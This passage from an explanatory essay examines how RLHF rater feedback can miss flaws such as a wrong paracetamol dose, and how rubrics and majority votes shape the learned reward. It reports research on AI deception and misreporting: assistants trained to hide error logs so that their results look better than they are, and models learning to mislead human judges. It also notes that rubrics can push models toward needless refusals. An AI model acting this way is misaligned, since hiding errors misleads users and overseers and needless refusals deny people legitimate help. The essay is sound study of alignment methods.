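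Part of the trouble is that a choice doesn't record how strongly a rater objects. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse the general problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", and whether a rater noticed the flaw fits that definition. They prove that standard training ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins, which amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most users are well off and slightly prefer other content. The few who need the grants care much more, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's.

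Averaging scores can avoid this if the scale has enough points. Suppose raters who miss the overdose give A 90 out of 100, those who notice it give A 0, and everyone gives B 80. If 20% notice it, A averages 72 and loses. On a five-point scale, where the corresponding scores might be 5, 1 and 4, A averages 4.2 and still wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking that average scores would give.

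They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a developer can mark down answers whose range extends to low scores. They tested this on Anthropic's data, which mix choices about helpfulness with choices about harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one in 25.1% of pairs. Two cautious versions of the new method did so in 20.3% and 13.4% of pairs, and were about 2 points less accurate at judging helpfulness. The same caution might let a minority of raters who spot an overdose lower A's score. It couldn't help with a flaw that nobody spots, and it could also penalise answers that people disagree about only because their tastes differ.

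The two-answer example may overstate the problem, because raters will also compare equally friendly answers. If only one of those answers has the wrong dose, and 20% of raters notice and apply a penalty of 3, the correct answer wins 59% of the time. The reward model then learns a penalty of about 0.37, which is an eighth of what the attentive raters apply but still lowers the wrong answer's score. If the language model can write a friendly answer with the right dose as easily as one with the wrong dose, that penalty may be enough to train it to give the right dose. A penalty that small is less likely to be enough when an accurate answer lacks something raters like, as when the accurate answer is "I don't know".

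### More raters with the same blind spot

Developers often collect several ratings of an answer and go by the majority. Suppose five raters check answer A independently, and the developer marks it as flawed if at least three report the flaw. If each rater has a 20% chance of detecting the flaw, the majority detects it only 6% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, the majority detects it 84% of the time. A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows that adding voters makes the majority more accurate when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong. With 25 raters at 20% each, the majority would detect the flaw less than once in 2,000 answers.

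Taking a majority vote on which answer is better also exaggerates individual raters' tendencies. In the first row of the table above, one rater picks B 39% of the time, but a majority of five picks it only 30% of the time. In the last row, B's share rises from 76% to 91%.

A developer could instead act whenever at least one rater reports a flaw. If each rater has a 20% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of five will catch it 67% of the time. But if each rater also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound answers, at least one of the five will object to 23% of them. This rule is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to send to a pharmacist than for labelling them.

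These figures assume that raters err independently, but raters who share a rubric tend to share its mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a similar problem among raters whose work distresses them. The paper argues that systematic bias from a distressed minority can survive aggregation and enter the reward, even in a large dataset, and examines how shared working conditions contribute. The argument is analytical, and its parameter values are illustrative too.

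### When every rater becomes stricter

Guidance might also make raters harsher on every answer by the same amount. As in the El Greco test, a uniform shift doesn't change raters' choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the known result that even unlimited comparisons can reveal the value of outcomes only up to an added constant.

Yes-or-no labels do change. Suppose a rater misses the flaw and judges A's quality to be 1 and B's to be 0. She calls an answer acceptable with probability σ(quality − k), where k is her strictness.

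| Strictness (k) | Picks A over B | Calls A acceptable | Calls B acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 73% | 12% | 5% |

A filter trained on the stricter labels will block more answers of every kind, including correct ones. At a strictness of 3, a majority of five raters will nearly always reject both answers, so the majority labels will contain almost no information about which answer is better. A developer who introduced the rubric to reduce overdoses could see raters approve far fewer answers and conclude that the rubric was working, even though raters still preferred the overdose as often as before.

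The shift cancels in comparisons only if it affects both answers equally. If a warning about medical errors makes raters suspicious of any answer that states a dose, but not of one that declines to, they will start to prefer refusals. The language model could then learn to refuse, even though no rater has become better at recognising a wrong dose.

### Citations and other surface signs

A rater may decide whether an answer meets a criterion by checking for something that usually goes with it. If a rubric asks whether an answer is well supported, she can count the links much faster than she can open them. Suppose 80% of raters say yes to any answer with links, and the other 20% open the links and say yes only if the sources support the claims. All raters will then say yes to an answer with good links, but 80% will also say yes to one with irrelevant links. Giving this criterion more weight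 would do harm, because it would also raise the reward for irrelevant links.

The best evidence that people do this comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which people asked two anonymous models with web search a question and voted for the better response. Users tended to prefer responses with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In a Bradley-Terry analysis of the votes, citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Between otherwise equal responses, one more unit of either would raise a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 57%.

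These users had no rubric. The analysis is correlational, so responses with more irrelevant citations may have been better in some way the researchers didn't measure. Still, people who checked the sources would probably value the two kinds of citation very differently.

Experts with access to the sources behaved differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions, and another 169 by PhD-level annotators. In both datasets, people preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall. In the smaller dataset, they also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a drop of 10.1 percentage points in an answer's chance of being preferred.

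This is also correlational, and it doesn't show that the experts read the sources, since anyone can see without opening a source that citation 7 has no entry in the list. A mismatch is still a surface sign, though a better one than the number of links. Hou and colleagues suggest giving raters clear rubrics for citations, or tools that show the relevant passage of a source. These remedies may work quite differently, because a rubric line on citations could just lead raters to count them more carefully, while the passage gives raters something to compare with the claim.

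A model can learn people's preferences about citations. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset of 6,000 sentences with people's choices about which ones should have a citation. Training language models directly on those choices made their use of citations match people's preferences more closely.

Reward models can also learn to favor other surface signs. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics that would lead an LLM judge to the same preferences as an existing reward model. One of the best-scoring rubrics for a reward model trained on general users' choices described concrete content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and included a preference for a confident tone. The rubric for a reward model trained on the choices of experts on OpenAI's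 policies put more emphasis on accuracy. A third reward model, for web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

A rubric of this kind is only an approximate description. For the general users, the judge with a rubric agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time. The two groups had also seen different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the contrast. The phrase about minor inaccuracies fits both users who noticed the errors but didn't mind them and users who never noticed them. Similarly, the web-page raters may not have tried the buttons, or may have thought they were being asked only which page looked better. A developer can't tell which explanation is right by studying the reward model, because the choices it learned from don't show the difference.

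### When training makes flaws harder to notice

The share of raters who notice a flaw can also change during training, because training changes the answers they read. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can send the error message somewhere the user won't see it. A user who takes a clean log as a good sign will prefer that log, so training will reward hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on what people observe always produces a system that makes its results look better than they are, accepts worse results in order to make a good impression, or does both. If a rater skims past an overdose in the fourth paragraph of an answer, the effect on the reward is the same, even though the overdose was there to read.

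Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something similar in an experiment where people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often. The false positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models may have become better at hiding mistakes, or their manner may have made people more willing to approve any answer. The false positive rate alone can't separate these explanations. If the models became better at hiding mistakes, then p fell during training, and a rubric that worked on early answers could fail on later ones.

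A trained model doesn't have to copy its raters' mistakes. If raters miss some errors at random, a capable model might still learn what they were trying to reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses experiments in which a model learns from a weaker teacher and avoids some, but not all, of the teacher's errors. It argues that a model is likely to learn the systematic errors, because a simple habit such as rewarding flattery explains a lot of the feedback. By the same reasoning, a model will probably learn more readily that raters like a warm tone than that a few of them also check doses.

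*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings are harmless to training or even help it, and that a reward model's ranking accuracy is often a poor predictor of how good the trained model will be. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers for tasks with verifiable answers, reports that systematic errors behave much like noise if the model can't exploit them to earn reward. In one set of results it cites, automated judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Those thresholds may not hold for human raters. But a model can exploit an error such as a missed overdose if it can make the wrong answer attractive more easily than the right one.

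### Is it wrong to change only what raters report?

Guidance can help raters notice more, or it can change only what they enter. Coyne's three roles for raters suggest that whether each effect is good depends on what the developer wants the raters' judgements for.

If raters extend the designers' judgement, they should enter what the designers would have entered, and the designers can freely overrule them. A detailed rubric, worked examples and tests against the designers' own labels are all appropriate, because they are meant to change what raters report. An expert's verdict is acceptable too if the designers share it, though a rater who only copies it adds nothing. Coyne thinks this role suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. It suits dose limits less well, because the designers presumably want the correct limit and not just their own opinion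 of it. Coyne allows for this by saying that designers who want to track a fact should choose raters who are good at tracking it.

When raters provide evidence about a fact, it is usually a fault if their reports change without a change in what they notice or understand. Coyne's example is medication dosage. A hint that directs raters to the dose, or a rubric that states the limit, should improve the evidence. Showing raters a verdict first can ruin it, because five raters who copy one pharmacist supply only that pharmacist's opinion. The exception is when a rater makes a reporting error, such as misreading the form. An instruction that corrects only the entry then improves the evidence.

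Developers can also use raters to learn what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. A rubric that defines "offensive" then replaces the opinion the developer was trying to measure. Coyne adds that agreement between raters is the wrong test of quality here, and that the developer should keep the share of raters who called the lyric offensive, because the ratings are meant to show disagreement in the community too.

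Raters with authority of their own act as a sample of the public and help decide what the system should do. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Their decisions are legitimate because the raters are independent of the designers, and they lose that independence if they are selected for agreeing with the designers or trained on the designers' examples. Experts can still give them facts. Coyne mentions a comparison between political representatives and juries, and a jury can hear an expert witness without losing its right to decide. Similarly, a pharmacist could tell these raters what 8 grams of paracetamol does to the liver, but should not tell them whether chatbots ought to discuss doses.

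One objection is that paid raters can't have authority over a company that writes their instructions and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that institutions do create bodies with power over themselves, such as independent agencies. So a company could give raters this role, but an agency usually has legal protection that a crowdworker lacks. A company might also claim to follow the public's judgement when its own rubric largely determined the answers. Coyne calls this misattribution, and warns that it can make responsibility for harm seem to pass from the designers to the raters. On this view, a company that changes raters' reports should say so, even if it has every right to change them.

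There is evidence that people often form preferences on the spot, so a rater may have no view about how much warmth should make up for an error until an instruction supplies one. In that case, the instruction hasn't distorted anything. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that answers constructed this way still contain some information, but only as long as the wording stays the same. This dependence on wording is a serious problem if the developer wants to present the result as what the public prefers, but not if the raters are extending the designers' judgement.

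A single choice between two answers mixes these roles. In the paracetamol case, the dose is a matter of fact, the tone is a matter of style, and whether a chatbot should give doses at all is a matter of policy. Coyne recommends collecting these judgements separately, with different people and instructions for each. A developer could ask five pharmacists only whether the dose is safe, and subtract the penalty directly from the reward whenever a majority says it isn't. With the earlier numbers, A would fall 2 points behind B, however many crowdworkers liked its tone. Somebody would still have to set the penalty at 3 rather than 0.5. Coyne leaves open who that should be, and notes that the same three roles apply to that decision.
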